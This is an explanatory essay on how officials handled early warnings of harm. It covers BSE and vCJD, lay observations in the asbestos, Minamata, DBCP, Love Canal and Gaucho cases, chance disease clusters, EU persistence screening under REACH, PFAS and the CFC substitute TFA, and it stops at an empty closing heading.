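Southwood's committee reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health. It added that if this judgement was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". The reassuring half rested largely on an argument from scrapie:

- BSE is scrapie that has passed into cattle.
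- People have eaten sheep with scrapie for more than 200 years without any sign that it causes Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), the best-known human disease of this type.
- So people are unlikely to catch BSE from cattle.

There was good evidence that scrapie in sheep did not cause CJD, because CJD was about as common in Australia, which has no scrapie, as in Britain. But concluding that BSE would not harm people either meant assuming that the agent behaves the same way after it changes species. In 1987 Richard Kimberlin and his colleagues reported that passing a single strain of mouse scrapie through rats and hamsters changed the strain, in some ways permanently. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite this work as evidence that nobody could predict which animals scrapie would infect once it had jumped to a new species.

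It was also uncertain whether BSE came from scrapie. If an official was 80% sure that it did, and 80% sure that, if so, the agent's behaviour had not changed, the probability of both would be only 64%. That would leave a 36% chance that the long history of people eating sheep did not show whether beef was safe.

In *Learning the Lessons of the BSE Crisis*, Cummings partly defends the scientists. Cummings argues that when investigators have almost no evidence about a new disease, they can rationally begin with arguments that logicians usually dismiss as fallacies. Investigators can act on these arguments before the research is finished, provided they abandon them when contrary evidence appears. By that standard, comparing BSE with scrapie was a reasonable start in 1987, but scientists needed to reconsider the comparison in 1990.

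### The cats, and "no evidence of harm"

In 1990 vets began to find a similar brain disease in domestic cats, which had caught it from food. Cats do not catch scrapie, so BSE could clearly infect a species that scrapie did not. That May, the government's Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee said it would not be justified to state categorically that there was no risk to people. In June the agriculture minister, John Gummer, told the House of Commons there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".

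No such evidence existed. There was only an absence of human cases, which meant little because related human diseases can take ten years or more to appear. Suppose an official in 1990 thought there was a 10% chance that people could catch BSE. If they could, there was perhaps a 99% chance that doctors would not yet have recognised a case, and if they couldn't, the chance was 100%. After hearing that there were no cases, the official should have lowered the estimate only to

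0.10 × 0.99 ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 1) = 9.9%.

In early 1988, one senior official correctly distinguished a lack of evidence from a lack of risk, writing that there was no evidence of human infection, "but we cannot say there is no risk". Confusing the two had also misled people about asbestos, when they took the absence of new cases as proof that the latest dust controls worked.

### Was the hazard outside accepted science?

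BSE was arguably a scientific surprise. Nobody had predicted an epidemic in cattle, and experts disagreed about what kind of agent caused it. Cummings notes that the few specialists in such diseases worked in small, scattered groups that no government had brought together to advise on a new one. Officials had no test to detect infection in cattle that still looked healthy.

But they did not need to accept the prion hypothesis to see a possible danger to people. They knew from experiments that scrapie could infect other species and was hard to destroy. They could also have learned from kuru, a similar disease that had killed many of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. Researchers had transmitted kuru to chimpanzees in 1966 and later linked its spread among the Fore to the custom of eating dead relatives. BSE could spread in a similar way because cattle were fed the remains of other cattle.

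Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that officials knew people might become infected and reassured the public anyway. They rely mainly on documents released to Lord Phillips's public inquiry. These show that ministry vets recognised the possibility in 1986 but thought the probability acceptably low. The ministry at first refused to make farmers report cases, partly because doing so might suggest that meat or milk was dangerous. In 1990 an official told ministers that the most "potentially inflammatory" parts of an expert draft on the safety of beef had been removed. One deleted passage said that no scientist could guarantee safety.

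The reassurances also made cheap precautions harder to introduce. In November 1989 the government banned brains, spinal cords and some other cattle offal from human food. It chose tissues that were easy to remove and worth little, and it exempted calves under six months. The next year, environmental health officers recommended cutting the meat off a cow's head before opening the skull, to avoid contaminating it with brain tissue. Ministers were uneasy about the existing practice, but civil servants persuaded them not to make a new rule because doing so would start a wider debate about BSE. Abattoirs had also heard that the offal ban was scientifically unnecessary. In 1995 inspectors making unannounced visits found 48% of abattoirs breaking the ban.

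The Phillips Inquiry judged the government less harshly. It concluded that the government had wanted to protect human health and had not favoured farmers over consumers, but that the object of its public statements was "sedation". An official can honestly think a danger is remote and still describe it as zero. For the years after 1986, when human infection was a case of uncertainty rather than ignorance, the documents support van Zwanenberg and Millstone on the main point, that the government claimed a certainty it knew it didn't have.

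Better decisions could not have prevented all the harm, since people had eaten many infected cattle before anyone identified BSE. Eradicating the disease would have meant slaughtering almost the entire British herd, at a cost of £12 billion to £15 billion. But delay increased people's exposure. By one estimate, between mid-1988 and the end of 1989, while the government was still deciding what to do about offal, people ate 30,000 cattle that were in the later half of the incubation period.

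### The American rule on scrapie

In the mid-1970s the US Department of Agriculture decided that sheep and goats that had scrapie, or had been exposed to it, should not go into human or animal food. It wanted to protect other flocks and was also concerned about a possible link between scrapie and CJD. Britain had much the same scientific evidence but took no similar step, so the state of knowledge cannot fully explain the British decision.

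Van Zwanenberg and Millstone suggest that a comparable rule might have prevented the BSE epidemic if the disease came from scrapie. This is doubtful, because American researchers later fed calves material from sheep with scrapie and saw no disease after eight years, and the origin of BSE is still unknown. The link that worried the Americans has not been shown to exist either. The American rule is better evidence that a government could act on a possible danger than that it had identified the right one.

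The United States was not consistently cautious. In *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows*, Aldy and Viscusi (2012) argue that it avoided a similar crisis partly because it was less exposed and had advance warning from Britain. They criticise American agencies for never fully comparing the costs and benefits of their BSE rules, and for forbidding a beef company to test its own cattle.

### Deaths, costs and silent carriers

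On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that ten people, all unusually young for CJD, had a new form of the disease, now called variant CJD (vCJD). Its advisers thought exposure to BSE was the most likely cause. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK* (2025), from the national surveillance unit in Edinburgh (NCJDRSU), records three deaths from vCJD in 1995, a peak of 28 in 2000 and two in 2008. The unit had identified 178 British cases by the end of 2023 (NCJDRSU, 2025). Its *Variant CJD Cases Worldwide* (2025) lists 55 in other countries, 29 of them in France. Three of the British patients caught the disease through blood transfusions.

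In 1999 the neurologist John Collinge thought there might be anywhere from 100 to a million more cases. There have been about 120 deaths in Britain since then. Aldy and Viscusi call the forecasts from this period "wildly inaccurate", but the huge range accurately reflected that nobody had a sound basis for a probability.

The crisis cost British taxpayers far more than early precautions would have. A minister told Parliament that spending would reach £4.4 billion by the end of the 2001–02 financial year, or about £3.9 billion after European contributions (Hansard, 2001). The beef industry also lost exports worth £700 million a year when the European Union banned them in March 1996.

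Some people may carry the infection without being ill. GPnotebook's *NvCJD* explains that the agent appears to multiply in lymphoid tissue before symptoms begin, so researchers looked for it in surgically removed appendices. In 2013 they reported abnormal prion protein in 16 of 32,441 samples, or about one in 2,000. At that rate, a population of 60 million would include about 30,000 carriers, although the study covered only people born between 1941 and 1985.

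A later survey made the result harder to interpret because it found seven positives among 29,516 appendices from people thought to have had little exposure to BSE. These appendices were removed before 1980 or came from patients born after 1995. Either exposure lasted longer than expected or the test also detects something unrelated to BSE. Most carriers may never become ill, but genes could also delay the disease. A patient with two different versions of the prion gene died in 2016, so GPnotebook is out of date in stating that all definite cases have been in people who inherited one particular version from both parents.

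### Surveillance today

European countries have tested healthy cattle at slaughter, as well as dead and sick ones, since 2001. The programme is shrinking because so few cases remain, and its cost could fall sharply (Cadogan, 2026, *BSE surveillance bill could be cut by 90%*). In Britain, vets also test any animal with suspicious symptoms (APHA, *Active disease surveillance*).

The whole United Kingdom reached the lowest international risk category for BSE in 2025. *Classical BSE case confirmed in Dumfries and Galloway* (Case, 2026) then reported a Scottish cow with classical BSE, the form that spread through feed. Researchers had long expected occasional late cases, according to Cadogan (2026) in *Farm View*. Months of enquiries failed to establish how the cow became infected (FarmingUK, *Investigators unable to trace source of Scottish BSE case*, 2026).

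Cattle also develop atypical BSE, which seems to arise spontaneously, usually in old animals. Farmers Weekly's *Single case of BSE confirmed on Essex farm* describes one such case and says that controls on feed and high-risk tissues remain in force. Britain does not actively test deer for chronic wasting disease, a prion disease that spreads among deer in North America. The *Annual report to Parliament on the monitoring programme for transmissible spongiform encephalopathies* says that Britain has had no confirmed cases, but that people must report suspected cases.

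### The four dates

The decisive harm is vCJD. For the practice of feeding animal remains to livestock, the dates are:

1. first wide use: the early twentieth century;
2. first evidence of harm from BSE: 1986, in cattle;
3. first published statement that people might catch BSE: 1988;
4. first effective action: 1988–89, with a ban on mammalian meat and bone meal in all farm animal feed in 1996.

The third date is June 1988, when the *British Medical Journal* published an article by Tim Holt and Julie Phillips, seven years before the first recorded deaths from vCJD. Ministry vets had been considering the same danger privately since 1986.

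## What workers, fishermen and neighbours noticed before experts did

The oyster growers of Arcachon saw deformed shells before any biologist suspected boat paint. Such observations appear in so many of the cases that the European Environment Agency, in the eighth of its twelve lessons of 2001, told officials to use "lay" and local knowledge as well as specialist expertise. **Lay knowledge** is what workers, users and neighbours of a technology know from experience. The agency claimed only that these people know different things from experts, not that they know more.

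### Two warnings about asbestos

Lucy Deane, a government inspector but not a doctor, warned about asbestos dust in 1898. She based her warning on cases of lung injury that doctors had attributed to the patients' work. She also reported that the government's medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like broken glass, and she suggested what kinds of death statistics would help. Other women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Policymakers received these observations in annual reports, and Gee and Greenberg say that nobody refuted them. Officials ignored them, and good evidence of asbestosis came only in 1930, 32 years after Deane's warning.

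In 1906 the doctor Montague Murray told a government committee about a patient he had seen in 1899, a 33-year-old asbestos worker. The man had told him that ten people were working in the carding room when he started there fourteen years earlier, and that he was the only one still alive. He said the others had died at about thirty. Murray told the committee he had "no evidence except his word for that", and nobody checked the man's account.

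If one young adult in ten died over fourteen years, which is if anything too high for the 1890s, the chance that nine particular workmates would all die is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The man may have forgotten people who left, and tuberculosis could have spread among people sharing a room, so this doesn't prove that asbestos killed them. But a clerk with the factory's wage books and the register of deaths could have tested the claim in a few days.

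### The fishing families of Minamata

The Chisso company's factory at Minamata, in southern Japan, began making acetaldehyde in 1932, using mercury as a catalyst. Its waste contained methylmercury, which damages the brain and builds up in fish. The European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease* suggests that the fishing cooperative's complaints may have been the first hints of the disease, but those complaints began around 1925, so the earliest must have concerned other waste.

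The fishermen noticed that barnacles did not grow on boats moored near the factory's outfall and that fish could not live in the water from it. The company replied that this was "not scientific, not supported by data". But the cooperative kept records of the catch, which fell from an average of 459 tonnes a year in 1950–53 to 96 tonnes in 1956.

In 1952 the fishermen asked the regional government for help. The company told officials in writing that it used mercury, and an inspector recommended analysing the waste, but the government did not follow this up. Around 1953 the local cats, which ate a lot of fish, began to stagger, convulse and die. According to Kumamoto University's *A Social History of Minamata Disease* (2022), the first newspaper article on anything connected with the disease appeared on 1 August 1954. It reported that "epilepsy" had wiped out a village's cats and that mice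 were multiplying.

In May 1956, a hospital doctor notified the health authorities of the first sick children. By November, university researchers had traced the disease to fish from the bay, and in July 1959 they named mercury as the poison. The national government did not accept that the factory was responsible until September 1968, sixteen years after the fishermen's request and months after the factory had stopped making acetaldehyde.

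The fishermen were right that the factory was damaging the bay, but they did not foresee that the fish would harm people, and their families kept eating it. In December 1959 a small local newspaper, probably informed by workers, correctly suspected that the acetaldehyde process was the source of the poisoning. The university researchers were studying a different process because the company had not told them about acetaldehyde, and they did not find methylmercury in the acetaldehyde sludge until 1962.

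In 1961, the doctor Masazumi Harada met a mother whose five-year-old son had been ill since birth. Doctors had told her that he had cerebral palsy and not Minamata disease, because he was born ill and had never eaten fish. She thought he had absorbed the mercury from the fish she ate while pregnant. Harada dismissed this as an amateur's notion, since he had learned that the placenta keeps poisons out. By the end of 1962, autopsies of two other children had proved her right.

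### A conversation at lunch

In 1977 several workers at a chemical factory in Lathrop, California, confided to each other over lunch that they were worried about not having children. They made DBCP, a pesticide that kills worms in soil. Their union arranged sperm counts for seven of them, and every count was zero or very low. A government team then examined thirteen production workers and found that nine had no sperm and the other four had very little, according to Bingham and Monforton, in *The pesticide DBCP and male infertility*. By September the United States had imposed an emergency limit on workers' exposure and suspended distribution of the pesticide. (Eula Bingham headed the agency that set the limit, so this is another chapter by a participant.)

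Nineteen years earlier, by 1958, the manufacturers Shell and Dow had found that DBCP damaged rats' testicles, and their toxicologists published the results in 1961. That year doctors examined workers at a DBCP plant but did not check their testicular function. This was institutional ignorance, and the men who most needed the knowledge were among those who lacked it. The DBCP levels measured in the air at Lathrop were also well within the recommended limit of 1 part per million, so an inspector relying on that limit would have seen no problem.

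### Love Canal

At Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York, a chemical company filled an abandoned canal with about 20,000 tonnes of waste between 1942 and 1953. A school and houses later went up on and around the site. In the 1970s residents complained to local officials about smells and about chemicals seeping into their basements. The state confirmed the contamination and declared an emergency in August 1978.

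Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, then telephoned her neighbours and mapped their illnesses. She thought miscarriages and birth defects were concentrated along old stream beds that might be carrying the chemicals beyond the first rows of houses. Officials at first dismissed her survey, but within months the state advised pregnant women in the wider area to leave, based on its own figures.

The residents were right about the leak, but the evidence on their health is mixed. A state follow-up of about 6,000 former residents, finished thirty years later, found roughly the usual rate of cancer. Birth defects were about twice as common among children born at Love Canal as among those born in the rest of the county, though the numbers were small.

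### The beekeepers and Gaucho

In the summer of 1994, French beekeepers found that many bees were not coming back from the sunflower fields. Others huddled on the ground or hovered in front of the hive as if lost. That year, farmers had begun sowing sunflower seeds coated with Gaucho, an insecticide that spreads through the growing plant. The beekeepers asked Bayer, which made Gaucho, whether it could harm bees, and Bayer's trials found no risk.

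Maxim and van der Sluijs explain in *Seed-dressing systemic insecticides and honeybees* why the usual methods were unsuitable. The standard test measured the dose that killed half the bees within 48 hours. This made sense for a spray, but it would miss a bee that survived and could not find its way home. Bayer's early chemical analysis could not detect less than 10 parts per billion of imidacloprid, the active ingredient in Gaucho, and public scientists later found mostly 2 to 4 parts per billion in pollen. The agriculture minister banned Gaucho on sunflowers in January 1999. In 2003 a committee of experts concluded that the estimated risks were worrying and agreed with what beekeepers had reported.

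*With or without Gaucho in sunflowers, the mysterious French bee malady continues* (SeedQuest, 1999) gives Bayer's reply, which calls the link a "temporal coincidence". Figures from a honey cooperative in western France partly support the company. The sunflower honey harvest was normal in 1994, Gaucho's first year, and kept falling after the ban, from 58% of its earlier average in 1998 to 43% in 2001. The beekeepers answered that Gaucho persisted in soil, and that farmers were still using it on maize and had started using a second insecticide. A 2009 report by the French food safety agency attributed the losses to several causes, including disease, but only 3% of its references dealt with imidacloprid. The European Union banned outdoor use of imidacloprid in 2018. The beekeepers were probably right that Gaucho harmed bees, but it is less clear how much of their losses it caused.

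### Why they saw it first

Unlike a toxicologist, a fisherman doesn't start with a list of effects to look for. The people of Minamata saw boat hulls bare of barnacles, floating fish, seabirds that couldn't fly and dead cats. A marine biologist, an ornithologist and a vet would have had to compare notes to see all of this.

Workers also see what people actually do, which may not be what regulators assume. During the BSE epidemic, British slaughterhouse staff knew that abattoirs were breaking the offal ban. The European Environment Agency thinks they knew more about this than senior officials, who relied on poor inspections. There is no sign that the staff told the government, and they had reason not to, since they would have been reporting their employers or themselves. Inspectors documented the problem in 1995, about six years after the ban began.

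How quickly these reports were confirmed depended less on the quality of the observation than on whether anyone tested it. Murray's patient gave a number, a place and a period, but his report was not confirmed for 31 years. The Lathrop workers had little more than a suspicion, but their union was willing to pay for a simple test.

### What experience cannot reveal

Murray's patient could connect the deaths to the carding room because they came within fourteen years. Mesothelioma takes about forty years to appear, and by then workmates have moved away or retired. An increase in a common disease is also hard to notice unless it is very large. Many couples have trouble conceiving, and the men at Lathrop saw a pattern only because the problem affected so many of them. No family could have noticed that DES had slightly raised a daughter's risk of breast cancer.

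Ozone loss from CFCs is the clearest example of a harm that users could not have noticed. Someone who used hairspray containing CFCs every day for thirty years would have seen nothing wrong, and no survey of users would have revealed the damage.

Experience can also give people false reassurance. The agency describes a "pensioners' party fallacy" among asbestos workers, who pointed to the healthy pensioners at the firm's Christmas party as evidence that the dust was harmless. Workers who had died or were very ill were not there. If asbestos had killed half of a group of 100 workers and disabled another twenty, the thirty able to attend would still have looked well. Murray's patient avoided this mistake by asking what became of everyone who had been in the room, as epidemiologists do when they follow a cohort.

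### Clusters that arise by chance

Neighbours often raise an alarm because several people nearby have the same disease. Such a cluster may have a local cause, but chance alone produces a great many. If a town expects m cases of a rare disease over some period, and the cases are independent, the probability that it gets exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−m) × mᵏ / k!

Take 1,000 towns, each with 4,000 children, and suppose that each expects two cases of childhood leukaemia in ten years. With no local cause anywhere, the formula predicts:

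| Cases in ten years | Number of towns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 135 |
| 1 | 271 |
| 2 | 271 |
| 3 | 180 |
| 4 | 90 |
| 5 | 36 |
| 6 or more | 17 |

In seventeen towns, parents will find at least three times the expected number of cases, and they will reasonably want to know why. If people watch for twenty equally rare diseases, the chance that a given town has at least one such cluster is 1 − 0.983²⁰, or about 29%.

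To find out whether a cluster is real, investigators first confirm the diagnoses, because "cancer" covers many diseases with different causes. They fix the area and period without looking at where the cases fall, since drawing boundaries around known cases can make a chance grouping look like a cluster. They calculate how many cases to expect given people's ages, and ask whether the suspected exposure came early enough and whether the most exposed people have the most disease. The best check is to look for the same pattern somewhere new.

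Minamata passes these tests easily. In the three worst-affected areas, 13 of 188 children born in 1955–58 had severe symptoms like those of cerebral palsy. Even at the highest usual Japanese rate, 0.6%, only about one would be expected. The probability of 13 or more by chance is about one in five billion, so such a cluster would not be expected by chance even among thousands of villages. In 1965 the same disease appeared near another acetaldehyde factory, at Niigata. DBCP also passes, since half of 106 workers examined at a Dow plant in Arkansas had low sperm counts or no sperm.

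Investigators fail to confirm most reported cancer clusters. In 2012, the epidemiologist Michael Goodman and his colleagues reviewed 428 American investigations of suspected clusters. The investigators had confirmed an increase for 72 of the 567 cancers in question (13%) and found a clear cause only once, which was asbestos in a shipbuilding area. They must have missed some real causes, because a few cases in one town are often too few for a statistical test to detect one. Even so, the figures are a useful corrective to the "Late lessons" cases, which were chosen because somebody's warning was right.

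### Two alarms that research did not support

In the 1990s women on Long Island, New York, suspected that pollution was causing breast cancer there, and Congress ordered a study. Researchers compared about 1,500 women who had the disease with about as many who did not, and found no link between breast cancer and the levels of DDT residues or PCBs in the women's blood. The suspicion was reasonable, and the study could not entirely rule it out, because blood taken in middle age does not reliably show exposure in childhood.

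The evidence against the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is much stronger. Many parents had seen the first signs soon after the injection. But children receive it at about the age when signs of autism become noticeable, so thousands of parents would see the signs follow the injection even if the vaccine had no effect. A 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, which the journal later retracted, made the fear seem scientific. In 2019 the Danish epidemiologist Anders Hviid and his colleagues reported on 657,461 children and found autism slightly less often among the vaccinated, with a hazard ratio of 0.93. By then, falling vaccination had helped measles return in several countries.

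These parents had the same kind of evidence as the French beekeepers, a change that came soon after something new. Nobody could have told from the reports alone which group was right. Laboratory work later showed that tiny doses of imidacloprid could disorient bees, while larger and larger studies of the vaccine found no sign of the harm the parents reported. A lay report is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. It can point to a harm that no specialist has thought to look for, but it needs the same testing as a specialist's idea. The first test often takes little work. At Lathrop it was seven sperm counts, and in 1906 it would have meant looking up nine names.

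## What the agency concluded, and rules that screen chemicals before harm is known

The advice to use lay knowledge is one of twelve lessons that the European Environment Agency's editors drew from the cases published in 2001. The editors also advised officials to admit ignorance, monitor for the long term, search for blind spots, consult several disciplines and check how people really use a technology. They recommended examining a product's claimed benefits and its alternatives, taking account of public values, and keeping regulators independent of industry. Finally, they urged governments to remove institutional obstacles and to act on reasonable grounds for concern, without waiting for full proof.

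Some of this advice had a precedent in radiation protection. By the 1950s people were using radiation to treat ringworm, remove hair and fit children's shoes. International experts in the field responded with the rule that any use of radiation must first be justified. Even so, surveys decades later found that a large proportion of medical X-rays were of doubtful clinical use.

The lessons can also conflict, because an official who always looks further may never feel ready to act. A Canadian model of fish stocks became more unpredictable as biologists added data to it, and research on the Great Lakes kept raising new possible causes for the collapse of bird populations. The editors therefore wanted every appraisal to say whether action should come before or after the research. Their example was the Swann Committee, a group of British experts who recommended limits on antibiotics in animal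 feed in 1969 despite gaps in the evidence. Officials later weakened those limits, and nobody followed up the committee's concerns about resistance until the 1990s.

### Preparing for an effect nobody has thought of

The editors asked how anyone can prevent an outcome that is, by definition, unknown, and answered that officials can often tell in advance how bad a surprise would be, even if they can't tell what it would be. CFCs, PCBs and MTBE were all artificial, long-lasting and certain to spread, so anyone could have deduced at the outset that any problem they caused would take many years to go away.

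Simple arithmetic supports this. If factories release E tonnes of a substance each year and it lasts τ years on average, the amount in the environment eventually levels off at

amount = E × τ

When 1,000 tonnes of a substance are released each year, the amount in the environment levels off at about 83 tonnes if the substance lasts a month on average, and at 100,000 tonnes if it lasts a century. If it proves harmful and the releases stop, 99% of it takes 4.6 times its average lifetime to disappear, which is less than five months for the first substance and 460 years for the second.

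The European Environment Agency's editors claimed only that screening out persistent and bioaccumulating substances would probably make surprises smaller. They also suggested treating one known harm as a sign that others may follow, since quick and obvious effects preceded slower ones for asbestos, benzene, PCBs and TBT. But there was no such early sign with CFCs or BSE. For surprises that get past any screen, the editors recommended broad monitoring and less dependence on single technologies. They admitted that none of these measures could prevent the consequences of ignorance, and that too much precaution is also expensive.

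### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty, now called **Collingridge's dilemma**, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time its harms are clear, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive.

CFCs fit this pattern well. In the 1940s, when a few factories made them, a government could have restricted them cheaply but had no reason to. By 1974 there was a reason, but whole industries relied on them for refrigeration, foam and spray cans. Asbestos fits less well, because Deane's warning came early and governments still did little. In its second volume, the European Environment Agency added that companies with large investments tend to recover their money before anyone seriously reduces the risk. It also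 blamed the near-monopolies of asbestos, CFCs, PCBs and leaded petrol for prolonging the harm, because their low prices didn't include the cost of the damage and kept better substitutes off the market.

Screening by properties eases the dilemma because a laboratory can measure persistence before a product is sold. Collingridge himself recommended the other remedy, preferring technologies that can be corrected quickly and cheaply if they turn out badly. Using a variety of technologies makes correction easier, though it doesn't make surprises rarer. Suppose each possible refrigerant has a 10% chance of a hidden harm. A country that uses only one has a 10% chance that all its refrigerators are harmful. A country that divides its refrigerators equally among ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one gas is harmful, but the expected share of harmful refrigerators is still 10%. Variety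 reduces expected damage when damage grows faster than use. If damage grows with the square of the use of harmful gases, the second country's expected damage is about a fifth of the first's. The second country also has other gases ready to replace a harmful one. But the calculation assumes that each gas's chance of harm is independent of the others, which is unlikely if the gases are chemically similar.

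### The thresholds in law

Governments were already turning persistence and bioaccumulation into legal tests when the first volume appeared. They signed the Stockholm Convention in 2001, and in 2006 the European Union adopted REACH, its main law on chemicals. REACH has one set of limits for substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), and a stricter set for those that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB).

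| Test | REACH, PBT | REACH, vPvB | Stockholm Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | Over 40 days (fresh) or 60 days (sea) | Over 60 days | Over 2 months |
| Half-life in sediment | Over 120 days (fresh) or 180 days (sea) | Over 180 days | Over 6 months |
| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days | Over 6 months |
| Concentration in aquatic animals compared with water | Over 2,000 times | Over 5,000 times | Over 5,000 times |
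| Evidence of toxicity | Required | Not required | Required, at least of possible harm |
| Long-distance travel | Not required | Not required | Required, for example a half-life in air over 2 days |

A substance counts as persistent if its half-life exceeds the limit in any one of water, sediment or soil. The limits are fairly strict. A substance with a half-life of 60 days is 99% gone about thirteen months after releases stop.

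The vPvB category is the closest the law comes to acting on ignorance, because officials can use it without evidence that a substance causes harm. Neither REACH category leads to an automatic ban, but the EU can require companies to get permission for each use, or restrict the substance. *Screening for PBT Chemicals among the "Existing" and "New" Chemicals of the EU* (Strempel, Scheringer and colleagues, 2012) used computer estimates to compare about 95,000 chemicals with the PBT limits and flagged roughly 3%.

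### Which of the cases would it have stopped?

| Case | How long it lasts | Build-up in aquatic animals | Result under today's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDT | Years in soil | Tens of thousands of times | Caught |
| PCBs | Years in soil and sediment | Tens of thousands of times for many | Caught |
| TBT | Days to months in water, years in some mud | Thousands of times | Caught, if someone tests the mud |
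| CFC-12 | About 100 years in air | Very little | Missed |
| MTBE | Years in some groundwater | Very little | Missed |
| Asbestos | Indefinitely | Not relevant | Outside the rules |
| Thalidomide and DES | Hours to days in the body | Not relevant | Missed |
| BSE | Years in soil | Not relevant | Missed |

DDT and PCBs are weak evidence that the screen works, because experts set its limits with such chemicals in mind. CFCs are a harder test, and today's limits would not have stopped them. REACH has no limit for half-life in air, and both laws require a substance to build up in living things as well as persist. A rule based on persistence alone would have caught CFC-12 easily.

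The same rule might have caught MTBE, which moves through groundwater without building up in fish. In 2023 the EU created hazard classes for persistent substances that are also mobile, meaning they travel easily with water. These classes govern labelling and don't ban anything by themselves.

The REACH limits cover only organic substances and compounds of metals with carbon, so they exclude asbestos. But the EU applies a kind of persistence test to mineral wool. Manufacturers can avoid a cancer classification by showing, for example, that half of the long fibres an animal inhales leave its lungs within ten days.

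No limit on persistence would have stopped thalidomide, which breaks down in the body within hours and can deform an embryo in that time. Patients took thalidomide and DES deliberately, so it made no difference how the drugs behaved in rivers or soil. Prions do persist, and researchers have found scrapie material still infectious after three years in the ground. But nobody was selling prions, so no company would have had a reason to test them. The screen works for harms caused by a substance building up in the environment, but not for harms that depend on the timing of a dose or on an agent that nobody knows is there.

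### Looking for the next ozone hole

In *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution* (2013), Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues used the CFC case to ask what would make a chemical a threat to the whole planet. They gave three conditions:

1. It disrupts a process that the earth depends on, as CFCs disrupted the ozone layer.
2. Nobody discovers the effect until it is, or will inevitably become, a global problem.
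3. The effect is hard to reverse.

MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Chemicals That Are Planetary Boundary Threats*, turned these conditions into profiles that researchers can compare with chemicals already on sale. Researchers can judge the second and third conditions partly from exposure, including whether a chemical spreads around the world, how long it lasts and whether its effects would be delayed. The first condition is much harder to judge, because the disruption may be of a kind no one has imagined. MacLeod and his colleagues therefore recommended choosing chemicals by exposure first, while other scientists monitor the earth's vital processes for unexplained changes.

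After Lovelock's 1973 measurements, screening for persistence would have put CFCs near the top of the list, but it would not have revealed the risk to ozone. A long list of persistent chemicals also gives a regulator limited help in deciding which to ban, since many of them may be harmless.

### PFAS

PFAS, or per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, are a large family of synthetic chemicals with very strong bonds between carbon and fluorine. They repel water and grease and withstand heat, so manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in raincoats, frying pans, fire-fighting foam, medical devices and microchips. They or their breakdown products can last so long that people call them "forever chemicals". According to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), studies over the last decade have linked exposure to cancer, reduced fertility,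 higher cholesterol and weaker responses to some vaccines.

PFAS were obviously persistent from the start, since that was the reason for using them. The American researcher Donald Taves reported signs of organic fluorine in human blood in 1968, and by 1976 he and his colleagues suspected that it came from commercial products. Yet governments did not restrict the first PFAS until the 2000s.

The bioaccumulation test made these chemicals look safer than they were. PFOA, long used to make non-stick coatings, leaves fish quickly through their gills, so it falls far below the limit of 2,000. But in people it has a half-life of two years or more. European regulators classified it as bioaccumulative in 2013 only after considering evidence from humans and other air-breathing animals. In one test, PFOS, a related chemical, built up in fish to about 2,800 times its level in the water, well under the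 Stockholm limit. Governments listed it in 2009 because of its high levels in predators such as polar bears.

Companies then often replaced a banned PFAS with another. The auditors found that the EU takes an average of five years to restrict one PFAS, and that more than 1,400 are in use. Restricting them one at a time would take 7,000 years, and restricting fifty at a time would still take 140 years. EU law is supposed to keep chemicals off the market until their makers supply safety data, but the auditors concluded that for PFAS this rule has largely existed only in theory.

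### Trifluoroacetic acid and other substitutes

The replacements for CFCs show how a substitute can solve one problem and create another. The first substitutes included HCFCs, which also damage ozone, though less. HFCs don't damage ozone, but they warm the climate. Carmakers then adopted HFO-1234yf, which breaks down in the air within days and has almost no direct effect on the climate. But it turns into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), an extremely persistent substance that rain carries into rivers, lakes and groundwater.

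| Refrigerant | Average lifetime in air | Damages ozone | Warming compared with CO₂ over 100 years | Share that becomes TFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | About 100 years | Yes | Over 10,000 times | None |
| HFC-134a | 14 years | No | About 1,500 times | 7–20% |
| HFO-1234yf | About 12 days | No | Less than 1 | Nearly all |

The two molecules weigh the same, so a kilogram of HFO-1234yf produces about a kilogram of TFA. Some pesticides and medicines also produce TFA.

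Industry scientists studied TFA in the early 1990s, and in 1995 Tromp, Ko and colleagues warned in *Nature* that TFA from CFC substitutes could build up in wetlands that dry out each season. This time, people had asked early where the gases would go and what they would become. They knew the answer and still chose a refrigerant that produces more TFA, mainly because they needed to limit warming.

Scientists disagree about whether this was a mistake. Arp, Gredelj and colleagues (2024), in *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)*, argue that TFA meets Persson's three conditions. The panel that advises governments on the environmental effects of ozone depletion has judged the risk from CFC substitutes to be very small until at least 2100. Present levels are low. Rain in Germany in 2018–19 contained about 0.3 micrograms of TFA per litre, while the most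 sensitive alga in early tests showed no effect at 120 micrograms per litre. If the level in rain doubled every ten years, it would reach that figure in roughly 85 years. In 2025 Germany proposed that the EU classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, because high doses given to pregnant rabbits had caused eye defects in their young. The main argument for acting now is that the accumulation is irreversible, since no one has a practical way to remove TFA from whole rivers and lakes.

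Substitutes in other industries have also carried risks. Some early substitutes for asbestos were fibrous minerals of about the same size, and they turned out to carry similar but much lower risks. Some manufacturers replaced bisphenol A with bisphenol S, which the EU identified as toxic to reproduction in 2023. People choose a substitute because it can do the same job, and the property that makes it useful may also make it harmful.

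### The European restriction in late 2026

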